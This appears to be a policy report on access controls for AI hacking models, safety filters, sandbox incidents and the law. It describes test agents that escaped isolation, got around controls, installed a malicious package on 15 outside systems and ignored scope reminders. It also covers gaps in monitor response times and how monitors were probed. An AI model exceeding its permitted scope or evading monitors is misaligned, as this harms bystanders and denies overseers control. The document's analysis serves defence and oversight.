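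OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, for work on systems that customers own or have explicit permission to test. Its lower tier, Blue, covers defensive work. The higher tier, Red, covers authorised attacks and vulnerability research, and individuals cannot normally apply for it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardened range in every run, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and refuses fewer requests only for users with Red approval. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. Even after approval, the looser settings stay off until an administrator allows them and the user turns them on in a request.

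The best outside evidence on access controls is Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and then used it regularly. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source. The unauthorized access came six months before the present tiers, so it doesn't show how well they work. Neither company's terms give the number of applicants refused or users later removed, figures that would help outsiders judge the vetting.

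### Filters on the public models

Anthropic now sells everyone models with almost the same capability as its restricted ones, but with a filter on their use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. With its safeguards off, the public Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6 per cent on CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. For these models, the cyber classifiers probably matter more than the list of approved customers.

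The security company Cycode explains that Anthropic blocks all users from getting help with work that has almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. Only vetted users can get help with work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability. When Fable 5 came out in June, it passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Opens Up Its Most Powerful AI Model To All* gave the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in code and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

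Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions and that the company's testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards. The 5 per cent figure doesn't show how much legitimate security work the safeguards block. Most sessions have nothing to do with hacking, so a filter could trigger rarely and still block most of that work. The figure also doesn't show how many harmful requests get through.

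On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards, MeriTalk reports. Officials evidently wanted more protection than the original filters provided, but their approval is not published evidence that the new safeguards work.

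### The case for and against restriction

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as a chance to repair flaws before attackers get similar models. In June, Anthropic also wrote that it lacked safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model's full hacking ability, and that it knew of no other developer that had them.

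Restricting access to a model gives defenders only a short time to repair flaws before open-weight models catch up. If Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models matched the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November. By November, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so defenders needed more time than the restriction gave them.

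Restricting access also favours large organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview in April. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof now needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't apply for that tier.

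OpenAI at first took a more open approach than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify many defenders with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations. The two schemes have since become much more alike.

The June suspension also cut customers off from tools they had started to rely on. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) says this caused frustration across the security industry. Parts of the US National Security Agency reportedly lost Mythos 5 too, according to GovCon Wire. The suspension would not have affected attackers using open-weight models.

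A partial answer is to share the model's results but not the model itself. Since August, Mythos 5 has scanned business customers' own code on request and returned a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers cannot ask it for an exploit, and a person must approve each repair. This gives small defenders much of the benefit but does little for penetration testers, whose job is to attack systems.

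### New rules for test runs

AISI and both developers changed their testing rules after the incidents. The changes differ most in how far anyone outside has checked them:

| | Promised | Reported as done | Checked by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff pause activity after a severe alert unless they can show it is false within 30 minutes | Automatic alerts to staff, and required monitoring of its strongest models | Reviewers tested the monitoring and found weaknesses |
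| Anthropic | Outside testers meet conditions on isolation, scope and monitoring | Outside cyber tests resumed under these conditions | No result reported |
| AISI | Staff justify internet access, and monitors watch runs live | Tighter internet controls and live monitoring in place by October | METR review planned |

OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for a responder to act starts when the responder is paged. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, so up to an hour could pass before anyone has to act. Within an hour, 15 systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package.

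The rule's best feature is that responders must now pause a run when they are unsure about an alert. Under it, the on-call staff who let a run continue on 27 June would first have had to establish that the alert was false. But a responder who confidently misreads an alert can follow the rule and still make the wrong decision.

OpenAI's stated end goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Anthropic reports that it already has something close to this for its internal tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic shutdown removes the wait for a person to step in but sometimes ends a legitimate run, which usually does little harm in a test.

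In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing. A METR employee had also found several in Anthropic's in March. These exercises tested the monitors, but not whether a tired engineer would pause an expensive run at minute 30. OpenAI could test that with an unannounced drill.

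OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the two-week pause was limited in scope. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Safety experts had told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's own risk policy may already have required it to pause development of the models involved.

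Anthropic sets conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The testing environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task can be solved and have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision. Both precautions respond to problems that occurred in 2026.

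Prompts should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first is still a valid instruction if the isolation fails, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real. A live monitor must also be given the permitted scope and end any run that goes beyond it.

These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic has reported only that it asked its partners to commit to them and resumed tests with them in place. It also says it will work with testers who need internet access to see whether they can reliably stop a run in time. AISI has also tightened internet access in its cyber ranges, which it used to grant by default and staff must now justify.

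### Incident reports and independent review

OpenAI kept its main promise about disclosure, which was to publish a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. It made the promise to Fortune (2026) on 24 July and published the report 33 days later. It was less clear whether OpenAI had told the US authorities promptly. The FBI declined to comment to The National (2026), and OpenAI and the White House cyber office did not immediately reply. In Britain, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found its own incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

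A victim may depend heavily on such voluntary reports. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the party that caused the harm also held most of the evidence, and examined it only after something else prompted a search. The firm suggests that companies seek contracts that require AI developers, testing firms and sandbox providers to notify them of incidents that reach the companies' systems. Such contracts can help customers, but not outsiders such as the owner of a website that happens to share its name with a fictional target.

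Outside reviewers get access on the developers' terms. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that the redactions affected its evidence. The assessment concerned the speed of AI research, but if a cyber incident were reviewed under similar terms, readers might have to take the conclusion on trust.

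### Criminal law and an attack nobody ordered

Laws against hacking are written for deliberate acts. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information. An espionage group that sends an agent into a government network clearly fits that description. A tester who tells an agent to attack a practice machine also intends to get in, but has permission.

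The closest earlier case is probably the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. Its author, Robert Morris, argued that he hadn't meant to cause damage, but a US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris did intend his program to enter other people's computers. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that intent in a tester who believed the agent was sealed in a sandbox.

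Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to a similar result for a different reason. If an agent strays into another system, the person running it commits an offence only if they know the access is unauthorised, even though their intent does not have to concern any particular computer. In either country, if staff learned that an agent was inside a stranger's system and chose to let it continue, prosecutors could argue that they had knowingly allowed the access, though that argument is untested.

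Civil claims look more promising for victims. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The federal hacking law also allows civil claims, but not for negligently designed software, so a victim of an accidental attack might have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler described the legal framework as still unsettled after Anthropic's July disclosure.

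### What the EU AI Act and US state laws require

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight mostly applies to systems other than agents that look for software flaws. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand, override and stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or to keep critical infrastructure safe. The ability to hack does not by itself put an agent on the high-risk list, and the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the infrastructure category.

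Under a different part of the Act, Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, including death, serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A theft of login details might count if it exposed personal data, but a failed attempt to plant malicious code probably would not. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

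The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model, while GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The drafters don't seem to have considered whether a laboratory test becomes real-world testing when the agent escapes.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. It doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

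Most categories of incident in the law require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the 2026 test incidents caused none of these. One category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents did get around controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so, and whether a hacking test is designed to provoke an escape.

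Even a clear case might not become public, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. For Anthropic's January incident, a deadline that starts on discovery would not have started until August, when staff first found it.

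### Permission for one system doesn't cover the next

A company that wants an agent to test its online shop can give permission for its own code and servers, but usually not for the payment processor, the email service or another customer on the same cloud platform. Under the Computer Misuse Act, consent has to come from someone entitled to control access to the system. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that an agent aimed at a company's own systems may attack its suppliers without anyone's permission.

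A human tester would often recognise the payment company's login page and stop. Mythos 5 frequently carried on within three steps of a reminder about scope, so listing the permitted systems in the prompt is not enough. The tester should also block all other addresses at the network level, get written consent from any supplier included in the test, and replace the remaining suppliers with dummy versions.

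Bystanders are harder to protect, because the agent may never target them. The systems that installed Mythos 5's package fetched it automatically, and nobody could have listed them in advance. Testers can still prevent such harm by restricting types of action as well as targets. An agent testing a shop doesn't need to publish software, open accounts or email strangers, and if it tries, the run should stop until a person reviews it.
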